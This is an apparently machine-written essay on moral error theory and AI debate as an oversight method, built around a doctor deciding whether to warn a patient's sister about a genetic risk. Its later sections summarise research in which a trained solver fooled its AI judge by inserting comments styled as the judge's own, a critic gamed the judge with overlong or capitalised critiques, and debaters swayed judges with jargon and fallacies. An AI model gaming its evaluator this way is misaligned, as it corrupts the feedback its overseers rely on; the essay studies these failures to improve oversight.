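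This works only against someone who admits that categorical epistemic reasons exist, as Cowie had in an earlier paper. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* concludes that such objections will do little to persuade people who already disbelieve in categorical reasons. A narrower error theory may also avoid the dispute. In *Moral Error Theory without Epistemic Error Theory*, Rowland bases one on skepticism about second-personal reasons, roughly those that come from one person's standing to make demands on another. A patient's demand for silence might create such a reason. Epistemic reasons would survive, because the reason a departure board gives us to believe a departure time doesn't depend on anyone's demands.

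AI debate doesn't depend much on whether the companions-in-guilt argument succeeds. If it does, there are categorical reasons, and error theory has lost its main support. If it fails, evidence still makes some conclusions more probable than others. No argument would be better than another only if evidential support were a categorical reason *and* there were no categorical reasons. Error theorists can reject the first claim, and Heathwood's example of wet streets suggests that they should. Wet streets make it probable that it rained, and that seems to be why it is reasonable to believe it rained, rather than the reverse.

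### Reasons to pursue one's aims

A parallel argument can be made against hypothetical reasons. If a person has a reason to do what would serve his aims, something seems to connect the aim with the act, and this connection doesn't seem to depend on what he wants. The connection would then be as suspect as a moral reason. If error theorists reject it, they can't say that the doctor has any reason to hold a debate, even if the debate would save his licence.

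Murphy's example makes the parallel look natural. Someone tells a smoker that he shouldn't smoke because it yellows his teeth. When the smoker says he doesn't care, the other person insists that he still shouldn't. This sounds much like the criticism of the liar. An error theorist could answer that the speaker is assuming the smoker has other aims, such as staying healthy. If quitting served none of his aims, he would have no hypothetical reason to quit.

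*The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* gives a harder case, in which a student wants to pass a logic exam tomorrow but also wants to watch television tonight. Her wish to pass gives her a reason to read the logic book, however much she wants to watch television. The paper infers that her wish counts in favor of reading the book in a way that doesn't itself depend on her wishes. It argues that if the only connection between her wish and reading the book were that reading would probably help her pass, nobody could ever fail to be practically rational.

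Error theorists disagree about how to respond. Olson thinks at least some claims about hypothetical reasons are just empirical claims about what people desire and how they can get it. Bart Streumer thinks such a claim isn't about a reason unless the speaker adds something like "you ought to do what you want to do", which he thinks is never true. Williams, in *Revolutionary Normative Subjectivism*, points out that the two need not disagree about any facts. Both can accept that reading the book would help the student pass while denying that she ought to read it in any further sense. They disagree only about whether to call the first claim a claim about a reason.

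Designers can therefore avoid the word "reason". The claim "This debate would help the doctor keep his licence" is true or false whether or not hypothetical reasons exist, and a doctor who wants to keep his licence will probably be interested in whether it is true.

### Correct by the rules

The rules of a practice such as chess matter only to someone who has a reason to take part. Bishops move diagonally, so a player who slides one along a row has made an illegal move, even if she has no reason to play chess or care about its rules. Murphy reports Olson's example from soccer, in which saying that Lionel Messi has a reason not to handle the ball means only that handling it would break the rules. Cowie also mentions etiquette and law. In a country with unjust laws, a person may have a legal reason to do something appalling but no reason that counts outside the law.

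A debate judge is like a referee. A verdict can be correct or incorrect under the judge's instructions, and nobody needs a categorical reason to follow them. A human judge may follow them because she wants her fee, and a developer can train an AI judge to apply them. None of these philosophers discusses AI debate, but their examples suggest testing a judge's instructions by asking whether a verdict under them could be correct if there were no categorical reasons.

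| Instruction to the judge | What would make a verdict correct | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Which side exposed more false factual claims? | The facts, and what each side showed | Yes |
| Whose advice follows the hospital's confidentiality policy? | The wording of the policy | Yes, if the policy avoids moral terms |
| Which side said the most useful true thing? | The facts, and the aim it would be useful for | Yes, if the instruction names an aim |
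| Which side argued more reasonably? | Depends on what "reasonably" means | Yes, if it means "with better evidence" |
| Which side gave the morally stronger case? | The weight of the moral reasons on each side | No |

The last instruction fails under error theory, which holds that there are no moral reasons to weigh. Judges could still give an answer, but no answer would be correct. Designers could instead ask which side more members of the hospital's ethics committee would find persuasive. That question has a correct answer, but the answer is a fact about the committee, and a debater might win by flattering its members.

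An instruction can also pass the test and still be useless. A judge told to count false claims might reward a debater for correcting the year in which scientists discovered the gene. Cowie makes a related argument that evidence for a trivial truth shows that it is probably true, but doesn't obviously give a person a reason to believe it if they have no interest in it and believing it would serve no purpose. A better instruction would tell the judge to count only errors that affect the estimate of the sister's risk. This is better because the people who use the debate want to know her risk, not because of anything in the rules of debate.

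### If no normative claim is true

Streumer extends error theory to all normative judgements, which are judgements about what people should do or believe. On his view, it isn't true that people should believe what the evidence supports, or even that they should take effective means to their ends. He also argues that nobody can really believe this theory, though other philosophers dispute that claim. Williams cites Cowie's 2019 assessment that a general theory of this kind is arguably the dominant form of moral error theory in the recent literature. A defense of AI debate that works only if error theory is limited to moral judgements would therefore leave out many of the error theorists it is meant for.

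These theorists can't ask what they *should* do with normative talk, because they think no answer is true. Williams suggests that they ask which policy would best promote their desires. He calls the answers "recommendations", and they are ordinary empirical claims. A critic might object that choosing without a reason is arbitrary. Williams replies that it would be odd to see that an act would get you what you want but refuse to do it until someone gave you a normative reason.

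Under his own recommendation, revolutionary normative subjectivism, a person first identifies what she wants a kind of talk to promote, then uses its words to report that desire or her beliefs about how to satisfy it. For example, someone who wants moral talk to promote everyone's happiness can say "giving to effective charities is right" and mean that giving to them promotes happiness. If it does, she has said something true.

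On this proposal, a judge who says there is good reason to accept a debater's estimate might mean that accepting it is an effective way to get true beliefs. If two judges who both want true beliefs disagree about this, one of them is wrong. But suppose one judge wants moral talk to protect trust in doctors and another wants it to prevent early deaths. They may name different winners when asked who made the morally stronger case, and both may be right, because each is reporting something different. Williams accepts that such disagreements are merely apparent. The proposal rescues the instruction that failed the test, but leaves each judge answering a different question. It would be simpler to write the aim into the instruction.

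The doctor would also misunderstand the verdict if he took it for an ordinary moral judgment. Williams thinks such misunderstandings need not be harmful, since people who believe in morality also benefit from keeping moral talk going. He cites studies in which moral talk changed behavior, including one which found that students ate less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it. But the doctor has to decide whether to call the sister, and he would presumably want to know that "morally stronger" meant "better for trust in doctors".

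### Acting as if something matters

Designers might hope to avoid all this with a wager. Their choice of debate system makes no difference if nothing matters, but it may make a great difference if something does, so they lose nothing by ignoring error theory and assuming that something matters. In 2006, the philosopher Jacob Ross argued more generally that people deciding what to do may set aside theories on which no option is better than any other.

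William MacAskill has objected to Ross's argument on the grounds that "nothing matters" may mean that options have no value at all, not even zero. Then someone who gives this possibility even a 1% chance can't calculate the expected value of anything, because one term in the sum is undefined. If "nothing matters" meant instead that all options were equally good, the possibility would cancel out of any comparison between them.

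The wager has a simpler problem when used against moral error theory, which implies that nothing matters morally. Things still matter to people, and the sister still wants to avoid cancer. A system that spends its effort looking for a moral truth that doesn't exist may serve her worse than one that checks her risk, so designers who ignore error theory do have something to lose.

Guy Kahane has argued that people who came to believe that nothing has value would stop caring about many of the things they now care about. Williams answers that a growing number of philosophers accept error theory about all normative judgements and don't appear to have lost their desires. This evidence is only anecdotal, as Williams acknowledges, and philosophers may be unusually good at keeping their theories from affecting their lives.

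Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, gives an example of how assuming moral facts could go wrong. Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie. An AI system could easily satisfy both. But suppose it wrongly takes the Golden Rule to be a moral fact. It might reason that since Alice wants others not to eat cake, she must not really want any herself, and likewise for Bob and pie. Worley concludes that designers should build systems that leave open whether there are moral facts. The example depends on the system being sure of one particular rule, and a system that assumed moral facts but was less sure what they were might have given Alice and Bob what they wanted. Still, it shows that the assumption can deprive people of something they want even if no moral fact is involved.

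Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider designers who are unsure which values an AI system should have. They examine arguments that natural selection shaped human values without tracking moral truth, which would leave those values unjustified. These arguments differ from error theory, since an unjustified value could still be correct, but they raise a similar question about how to act under doubt. One policy, My Favorite Theory, is to follow the moral theory that seems most probable. A designer who gave error theory a 10% chance and some rival 60% would then ignore error theory. Dale and Saad object that this policy doesn't account for how much is at stake if a less probable theory is true.

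Dale and Saad prefer a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when a majority, or all, of its members agree. In their illustration, researchers fine-tune three copies of GPT-4 to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The researchers then show them made-up evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how humans evolved. The members vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. One vote against is enough to prevent the killing. Dale and Saad expect that an argument that misleads one member will often fail to mislead another, so the parliament will err toward doing nothing. They are undecided about letting members debate before voting. Debate could make the decisions easier for people to follow, but it could also encourage groupthink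 or collusion.

None of their example members is an error theorist. One could be awkward to include because it would find no moral reason to vote either way, so designers would have to tell it to vote on some other basis, such as what the people affected want. The preference for doing nothing also assumes that waiting is safe. Dale and Saad acknowledge that this assumption fails in combat and on the highway. It may fail in the gene case too, because a parliament that couldn't agree would leave the doctor silent while the sister's chance to prevent the cancer ran out.

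## Can debate settle the facts in a moral dispute?

Error theorists think it is never true that telling the sister would be wrong, but they can agree that she has a 50% chance of carrying the variant. Much of what the two AI systems say about her will also be factual, so a judge can be right or wrong about it.

### The facts in the gene case

The system arguing that the doctor should tell the patient's sister will cite her risk of cancer and how far early screening would lower it. The other will warn that if doctors tell relatives against a patient's wishes, people will avoid genetic tests. These claims can show that telling is right or wrong only when combined with a moral premise, such as that doctors ought to prevent serious illness when they can. Error theorists can accept the factual claims and reject only the moral premise.

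Designers could build a debate around this split. The procedure below is a sketch that adapts existing debate designs:

1. Each system lists the claims its case depends on.
2. A person marks each claim as factual or moral, and rewrites any that are both.
3. The systems debate each factual claim separately.
4. The judge estimates how probable each claim is, and doesn't say what the doctor should do.
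5. The systems earn rewards only for these estimates. If the judge gives a claim a probability of 0.7, its defender scores 0.7 and its opponent 0.3.
6. The doctor receives the estimates.

In the gene case, much of the debate would be about a few numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the sister carries the variant, *t* the amount by which telling her raises the chance that she gets tested, *c* a carrier's chance of developing the cancer, and *s* the share of those cancers that screening would prevent. The chance that telling her prevents a cancer is then roughly *p* × *t* × *c* × *s*.

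We know *p* is 0.5. Suppose the judge has accepted 0.6 for *c* and 0.5 for *s*, which are made-up figures. For *t*, the system in favor of telling could cite *Privacy Implications of Contacting the At-Risk Relatives of Patients*, which reports a review of 87 studies. Direct contact from health professionals raised relatives' uptake of testing from 40% to 62%. That 22-point increase would make *t* 0.22 and the chance of preventing a cancer about 3%.

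The same system could then argue that 0.22 is too low. Doctors usually rely on patients to tell their relatives, and according to *A Focus Group Study of Perceptions of Genetic Risk Disclosure*, a third to a half of relatives at risk hear the news. But this patient doesn't want the sister to know. If the sister would never get tested without the doctor's call, *t* might be 0.62, and the chance of preventing a cancer about 9%. The other system could reply that the 62% figure comes from an article about contact that patients have agreed to, and that a sister who learned of the patient's refusal might react differently. An error theorist could judge this exchange, because it is about what would happen if the doctor called.

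The claim about other patients is harder to settle. *The law of genetic privacy* says only that a duty to warn relatives "might discourage individuals from obtaining genetic testing". A debater could also cite a survey of 397 American patients, described in the review *Health-care professionals' responsibility to patients' relatives in genetic medicine*. About half thought that health professionals should be punished for giving relatives specific medical information without permission. The opponent could reply that patients who disapprove of disclosure might still get tested. Unless one of the debaters can cite a study of what patients actually did, the judge should report that the claim is uncertain.

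*The law of genetic privacy* also notes that the US federal privacy rule prohibits doctors from giving relatives a patient's genetic information without consent. The rule matters to an American doctor who wants to keep his licence, and a judge can check what it says.

The choice of facts to debate still depends on what the people involved want to know, which may differ between the patient and the sister. Letting both systems add facts to the list would at least make it harder for either to leave out those that hurt its case.

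### Words like "cruel" and "harm"

Some claims are hard to mark as factual or moral because they use what philosophers call thick words, which describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls the patient's refusal cruel means that the patient is knowingly letting the sister suffer, or doesn't care whether she does, and also condemns the refusal. An error theorist can accept the description but not the condemnation. The person who rewrites the claims could replace "Is the refusal cruel?" with "Does the patient know that the sister could die of this cancer?"

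"Harm" is easier to miss because it sounds like a medical term. One system may say that the doctor's silence harms the sister. The other may answer that silence leaves her as she was, while a phone call would harm her by making her anxious. They could agree on everything that will happen to her and still disagree about which choice harms her, because they compare her situation with different alternatives. A better question is whether she is more likely to get cancer if the doctor keeps quiet than if he calls.

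The philosopher John McDowell doubted that people can always separate the two parts of a thick word. Someone who didn't share the moral outlook behind "cruel" might be unable to tell which new acts it applies to. If he is right, no list of neutral questions will fully replace the word. But the doctor can still learn what the patient knows and what is likely to happen to the sister.

### Does debate help judges with facts?

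Early evidence for debate came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), in which AI systems debated questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and software checked the quotations. The judges saw only the debate. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they had no help. In consultancy, where a single AI system replaced the debaters, they scored 78% and 54%.

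*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics and science. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it clearly beat judges who answered alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. The researchers also admit that consultancy is easy to beat, because they made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A hospital committee might be more like the judges in the story experiment, since the debaters could have read hundreds of papers on screening that its members have not.

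Committee members would also bring opinions about the facts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied whether debate corrects such opinions. Their questions had correct answers, unlike the moral questions in the group's 2025 study. For each of ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that such flights weren't viable. People who think that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the false statement.

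The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. Participants chose the statement they thought was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the basic debate experiment, they then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Of these 92 people, 41.3% chose the true statement before the debate and 57.6% chose it afterwards. Nineteen switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. Most of the improvement came from people who started with a false belief about the general topic.

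Consultancy didn't improve accuracy. Among 80 people who questioned a single AI system, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly found that when people had little confidence in their answers, conversations with AI systems persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as truths.

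The gain from debate is encouraging but modest. The judges went from somewhat below the 50% expected from guessing to somewhat above it. The consultancy group happened to start about ten points higher than the debate group, so the two groups finished only about nine points apart. When Carro and colleagues asked another 89 people about a different part of the topic after the debate, 58.4% were right, which isn't clearly better than chance.

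Combining several judges' answers produced the highest accuracy. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. After the debate, the two methods differed by only two groups, which is weak evidence for weighting. In a separate experiment, discussion among judges did not improve accuracy, with 63.0% right before it and 62.2% after.

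AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and the larger models probably knew most of the answers already. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The opposite happened in panels of different models, although the researchers call these results preliminary.

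### Mistakes that debaters can exploit

A judge's random mistakes will hurt dishonest debaters about as often as they help them. A judge who makes the same mistake every time is a bigger problem, because debaters can learn to trigger it. Voudouris, Witte and Akata discuss this in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues' summary of that paper, systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and juries with varied members might reduce the risk.

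Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested some of these errors on 369 people. Each person read a debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as padding, jargon or a logical fallacy. The trick moved judgments toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary padding and jargon might matter less, although a debater trained to win would presumably look for the tricks that work.

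Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of learning in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge scores the system being trained. The researchers trained a system to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker system judged its answer correct. Without an opponent, the solver learned to fool the judge. For example, it added comments written to look as if they came from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

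The researchers then trained a critic to argue against each solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. This is good evidence that an opponent can limit how much a solver exploits a judge's errors.

But the critic exploited the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. Even then it sometimes quibbled over a problem's wording, for instance by asking whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones, and a debater could quibble much more over a word like "harm".

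In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe how the critic used capital letters and demanded that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic" flaw. They can tolerate a critic that lies because they discard it after training, and users see only the solver's first answer. A doctor who read the whole debate about the sister would also see the critic's lies, so the procedure above gives him only the judge's estimates, though he may reasonably want to know what they are based on.

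Judges can also carefully check the wrong thing. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI judges logic puzzles in which a debater proposed a rule. In at least 89% of the cases where the judge wrongly accepted an answer, it had checked the debater's own examples without testing the rule on the part of the puzzle that mattered. Similarly, a judge in the gene case could confirm that 0.5 × 0.22 × 0.6 × 0.5 is about 3% without asking whether 0.22 is the right number for a sister who would otherwise hear nothing.

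### Questions with known answers

The researchers could calculate all these accuracy figures only because they already knew the answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the logic puzzles, explains that the researchers eventually want to use debate on things like research proposals, but if they had started there, they couldn't have told whether the judge was right. Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarized topics partly for the same reason. If a debate changed people's minds about such a topic, that wouldn't show that their judgment had improved.

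So the experiments don't show how well debate works on facts that nobody has established, such as how many patients would avoid testing. They also provide little evidence about how it works on facts that people care about for moral or political reasons. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (Rahman et al., 2025) came closer to testing these, using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. According to Carro and colleagues, human judges' accuracy improved less in that study than in their own, although the judges in the 2025 study also started out more accurate.

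Hard legal cases often lack agreed answers too. PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be “Talked Into” Verdicts* (2026) describes research by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, who found that the quality of the arguments could significantly influence AI decision-makers on difficult legal questions from real cases. That might be good, since judges ought to respond to better arguments, or it might mean that the side with the better speaker wins. Kenton and colleagues (2026) warn that AI judges may be much worse at telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones on subjective questions than in mathematics.

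Researchers could eventually check the factual claims in the gene case, unlike the moral one. They could hold debates about studies still under way and score the judges when the results come out.

### Disagreement after the facts are settled

Some moral disagreement would disappear if people agreed on the facts. A committee member who opposes telling only because she expects patients to avoid testing should change her mind if a good study shows that they don't. Moral realists often answer Mackie's argument from disagreement by saying that many moral disputes are like this.

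Some moral disagreements don't seem to rest on disagreements about facts. The philosopher Richard Brandt, who studied Hopi communities in Arizona in the 1940s, found that many people there saw little wrong with children's rough play with captured birds, which often killed the birds. He looked for a factual belief that would explain why they disagreed with him, such as that birds feel no pain, but couldn't find one. This is one observer's account of one case, and he may have missed a relevant belief, but it suggests that people can agree on the facts and still differ about what is wrong.

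Surveys about genetic information suggest that people's answers also depend on whose place they imagine themselves in. According to *Health-care professionals' responsibility to patients' relatives in genetic medicine*, almost all the studies it reviewed probably led participants to think as patients whose information a doctor might share, and in about half of them patients were unfavorable to sharing. In *Direct notification by health professionals of relatives at-risk of genetic conditions*, 85% of 1,030 Australians said they would want to be told about a genetic risk if the condition was preventable or treatable early. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the Australians were asked about contact made with the patient's consent. But one person could easily give both answers without changing her mind about any medical fact.

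*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgment and contested values as separate obstacles to supervising AI systems. Designers could try to separate them in a moral dispute by asking committee members for their moral verdicts and factual estimates before and after the debate. Suppose two members end up agreeing that a doctor's phone call has a 9% chance of preventing a cancer and would probably end the patient's trust in him. If one still wants the doctor to call and the other doesn't, another debate about screening probably won't change either member's mind.

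## Why seek consistent commitments if all are false?

Suppose the committee member who wants the doctor to call also thinks that doctors should never reveal a patient's test results without permission. The doctor can't satisfy both commitments. The committee member could learn this from a debate even if she has made no mistake about screening.

People usually take a conflict like this as a sign of error, because anyone who accepts two contradictory claims has at least one false belief. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, apply this to a person who judges the same act differently on different days. At most one of the judgments is correct, and if we can't tell which, we have reason to distrust both. But an error theorist thinks both are false. On that view, if the committee member gives one up, she has one false belief instead of two, and she would do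 better still to give up both.

An error theorist who wants consistent commitments therefore needs a hypothetical reason for wanting them.

### What consistency is good for

People use commitments to decide what to do, and a doctor can't follow a policy that requires him both to warn the sister and to keep quiet. Whatever he does, the hospital's board could discipline him for breaking one rule, and he could defend himself by citing the other. A hospital that wants to control what its doctors do therefore has reason to make its rules consistent.

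Consistent commitments also help people predict what the hospital will do. A patient deciding whether to take a genetic test may want to know who will hear the result. If the hospital's rules conflict, the patient has to guess. Patients could still predict what would happen if every doctor kept results confidential regardless of the rules, so a consistent code helps most in new cases, where doctors have no settled habit.

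The hospital may also have promised this patient, before the test, that the result would stay private. Error theorists don't think it would be wrong to break that promise, but doing so might make future patients less willing to rely on the hospital's promises. A committee that keeps track of these promises can check whether a proposed rule would break any of them.

The money pump argument gives a similar reason to avoid inconsistent preferences, as Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do large language models rank moral values?* Suppose the committee prefers strict secrecy to deciding case by case, deciding case by case to mandatory warnings, and mandatory warnings to strict secrecy. It would pay a little for each switch to a policy it prefers, and after three switches it would be back where it started with less money. The argument assumes only that the committee would rather keep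 its money, so it doesn't depend on any moral claim being true.

These practical reasons apply to fewer inconsistencies than the reason from truth does. A contradiction guarantees a false belief even if nobody acts on it, but a conflict between two rules causes the hospital problems only if a case is likely to fall under both.

### The gene case, move by move

In 1970 the philosopher Charles Hamblin described dialogue games in which each player has a commitment store, a running list of what that player has asserted or conceded. A store isn't a list of beliefs, so an error theorist can have one. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe later distinguished assertions, which a player must defend if challenged, from concessions, which a player only lets the opponent use.

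An AI debate could use a store roughly as follows. It begins with two rules that both systems and the committee accept. Under the consent rule, a doctor does not disclose a patient's genetic results without the patient's consent. Under the warning rule, a doctor warns an identifiable person of serious harm that the warning could help prevent.

1. The system for telling asks whether the warning rule covers patients' relatives. The system for silence concedes that it does, and the judge adds this to the store.
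2. The system for telling asks whether the doctor knows who the sister is and whether screening could prevent the cancer. The system for silence concedes both facts.
3. The system for telling points out that the warning rule requires the call and the consent rule forbids it. The judge checks that the doctor could follow either rule alone but not both, and records a conflict.
4. The system for silence proposes an exception to the warning rule for warnings that would reveal a patient's results without consent. The judge replaces the old warning rule with this one. The conflict is gone, and the doctor keeps quiet.
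5. The system for telling tries another case. A patient has a variant that can make common anesthetics fatal and forbids the doctor to tell anyone. The patient's brother, who may have it too, is having surgery tomorrow. The committee says that the doctor should warn him, and the judge records that this conflicts with the consent rule.
6. The system for silence proposes that both rules allow disclosure when the harm could happen within days. The brother gets a warning and the sister doesn't.
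7. The system for telling proposes that both rules allow disclosure whenever silence could cost a relative's life. The brother and the sister both get a warning.

The judge records that either proposal would remove the conflicts and reports what each would mean for the brother and the sister, but doesn't rule on which is right. The committee should confirm every concession. Otherwise a debater could protect its side by conceding nothing, or concede a rule that no committee member accepts.

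De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, automated a check like the one in move 3. They had a language model find dilemmas in classic novels and translate each into logic, with a premise *P* describing the situation and statements *D*₁ and *D*₂ describing what two duties demand. A solver then checked that *P* ∧ *D*₁ and *P* ∧ *D*₂ were each possible but *P* ∧ *D*₁ ∧ *D*₂ was not. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The solver checks only the translation, so it can miss a compromise that the novel allows. It also can't represent one duty as outweighing another, which the debaters argue about from move 4 onward.

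### Conflict between false claims

"Disclosing any patient's results is wrong" seems to entail "disclosing this patient's results is wrong", and people can see this without deciding whether either claim is true. But the usual definition of entailment creates a problem for error theorists. It says that one claim entails another if there is no possible situation in which the first is true and the second false. If moral claims are false in every possible situation, as Tiefensee and Wheeler take error theorists to believe, then "disclosing results is wrong" entails every claim, including that disclosing results is obligatory. Every set of moral claims would also be inconsistent, so a debater could correctly accuse its opponent of inconsistency for making just one moral claim.

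The solver's method avoids this problem because *D*₁ and *D*₂ describe what the doctor does, not whether he should do it. "No act follows both rules" is an ordinary claim, and it is true in the gene case. Debate can track such conflicts even if no moral claim is or could be true.

The method doesn't cover moral claims that don't prescribe an action, such as "the patient is a selfish person". Perl and Schroeder (2017), in *Attributing Error Without Taking a Stand*, suggest an approach that might cover them. Like Salinger, they think the two sides of a moral dispute share a false presupposition, and they argue that this separates evidence within ethics from evidence about error theory. A judge could then ask what follows once both sides grant the presupposition, just as someone who knows that Jill never fell can see that "Jill stopped falling" conflicts with "Jill is still falling". But if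 the presupposition couldn't possibly be true, asking what follows from it raises the same difficulty about entailment.

### Reflective equilibrium without truth

Moves 4 to 7 resemble reflective equilibrium. As the philosopher Norman Daniels describes it, people work back and forth between principles, theoretical considerations and judgments about cases, and revise any of them until they fit together acceptably. Here a judgment about a case, the committee's view about the brother, leads the debaters to revise a principle. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that Daniels wanted the background theories to have support largely independent of the moral judgments. A theory about whether patients avoid genetic tests would qualify.

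If there are moral truths, considered judgments might be rough measurements of them, and a principle that fits many judgments might be right, just as a curve that fits many data points might be. Error theorists think the judgments don't measure anything, so for them a good fit isn't evidence of truth. Some researchers fit principles to judgments without assuming that a good fit indicates truth. *Attributing Responsibility in AI-Induced Incidents* (2024) proposes a computational version of this method for deciding who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, and notes that its result is "not necessarily truth-conducive". The aim is a coherent set of beliefs that people would find acceptable.

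Used in this way, reflective equilibrium is like revising a contract. If the committee drops its judgment about the brother, it only has to decide whether it can accept the result, not explain how it misperceived a moral fact. It has less freedom to revise the background theories, because their truth doesn't depend on how well they fit its rules.

The forum post *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* recommends AI debate for this kind of reflection, as Irving and Askell did. Like them, it warns that people may reach different equilibria. That would disappoint a realist who hoped the method would lead everyone to the truth, but an error theorist has no reason to expect everyone to reach the same equilibrium.

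### How consistent are models and people?

An AI judge won't be much help if its verdicts depend on the wording of the question. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models to judge 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum. Small edits to a story changed the verdict 7.5% of the time, about as often as asking again without any edits. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed it 24.3% of the time. When the researchers asked for verdicts in three formats, all three matched in only 35.7% of cases. One of those formats was free-form advice, which another model had to sort into categories, so some mismatches may be sorting errors.

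Those models, such as GPT-4.1, were already old. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each gave the same yes-or-no verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrased dilemmas. Turning on a model's reasoning mode changed the ethical theory it cited more often than it changed the verdict. This matters for a commitment store because it has to record the principles as well as the verdict.

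Wasson and colleagues had five models choose the morally worse of two violations, such as a harm and a disloyalty, and tested whether each set of choices fit a single ranking of principles. Of 60 sets, 36 did, but only 8 did so firmly. Reversing the order of the two options changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. When the researchers averaged each model's choices, four of the five models seemed to have a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of those four, the ranking matched none of the separate sets. The models answered without reasoning first, so they might do better in a debate. Still, designers shouldn't treat a consistent average as evidence that the separate verdicts are consistent.

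Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, report that three small models contradicted themselves even within one ethical theory, in 25% of answer pairs on duty-based questions and 22% on utilitarian ones. These figures may be too high, because the researchers counted as a conflict at least one pair of answers that a person could easily accept together. According to one answer, the morality of a lie depends on its motives and consequences, and according to the other, it depends on weighing honesty against harm.

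People's moral judgments aren't very stable either. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six scenarios, asked whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five in each, and asked again about a week later. The second time, 49% of the ratings were different, and 14% had moved to the other side of the scale. A committee should probably confirm the entries in its store more than once.

### Does argument help?

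De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model to write moral arguments that it would itself judge good. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards. But when the model was given each person's account of a dispute in turn, it still sided with the narrator both times in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. The researchers treat this as a failure of validity, but it is also a kind of inconsistency that would matter to a patient and a sister who each asked for advice. The training also made the model a less consistent judge of other people's arguments. Reversing the order of two arguments changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%.

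In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict when both models in a debate answered at once, but often followed the other model when they took turns. The study measured whether the models came to agree, but a model could agree with its partner about every dilemma and still treat similar cases differently.

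The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell have argued that consistency reasoning has a powerful effect on people's moral judgments. In this kind of reasoning, someone notices that she judges two similar cases differently, can't find a relevant difference, and revises one judgment. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) find little support for Kumar and Campbell's claim. Kumar and Campbell rely on studies in which people were more likely to judge two trolley dilemmas alike if they saw a particular one first. In one study, the order shifted ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and other explanations also fit the result. Rehren and Blunden know of no research on whether such changes last.

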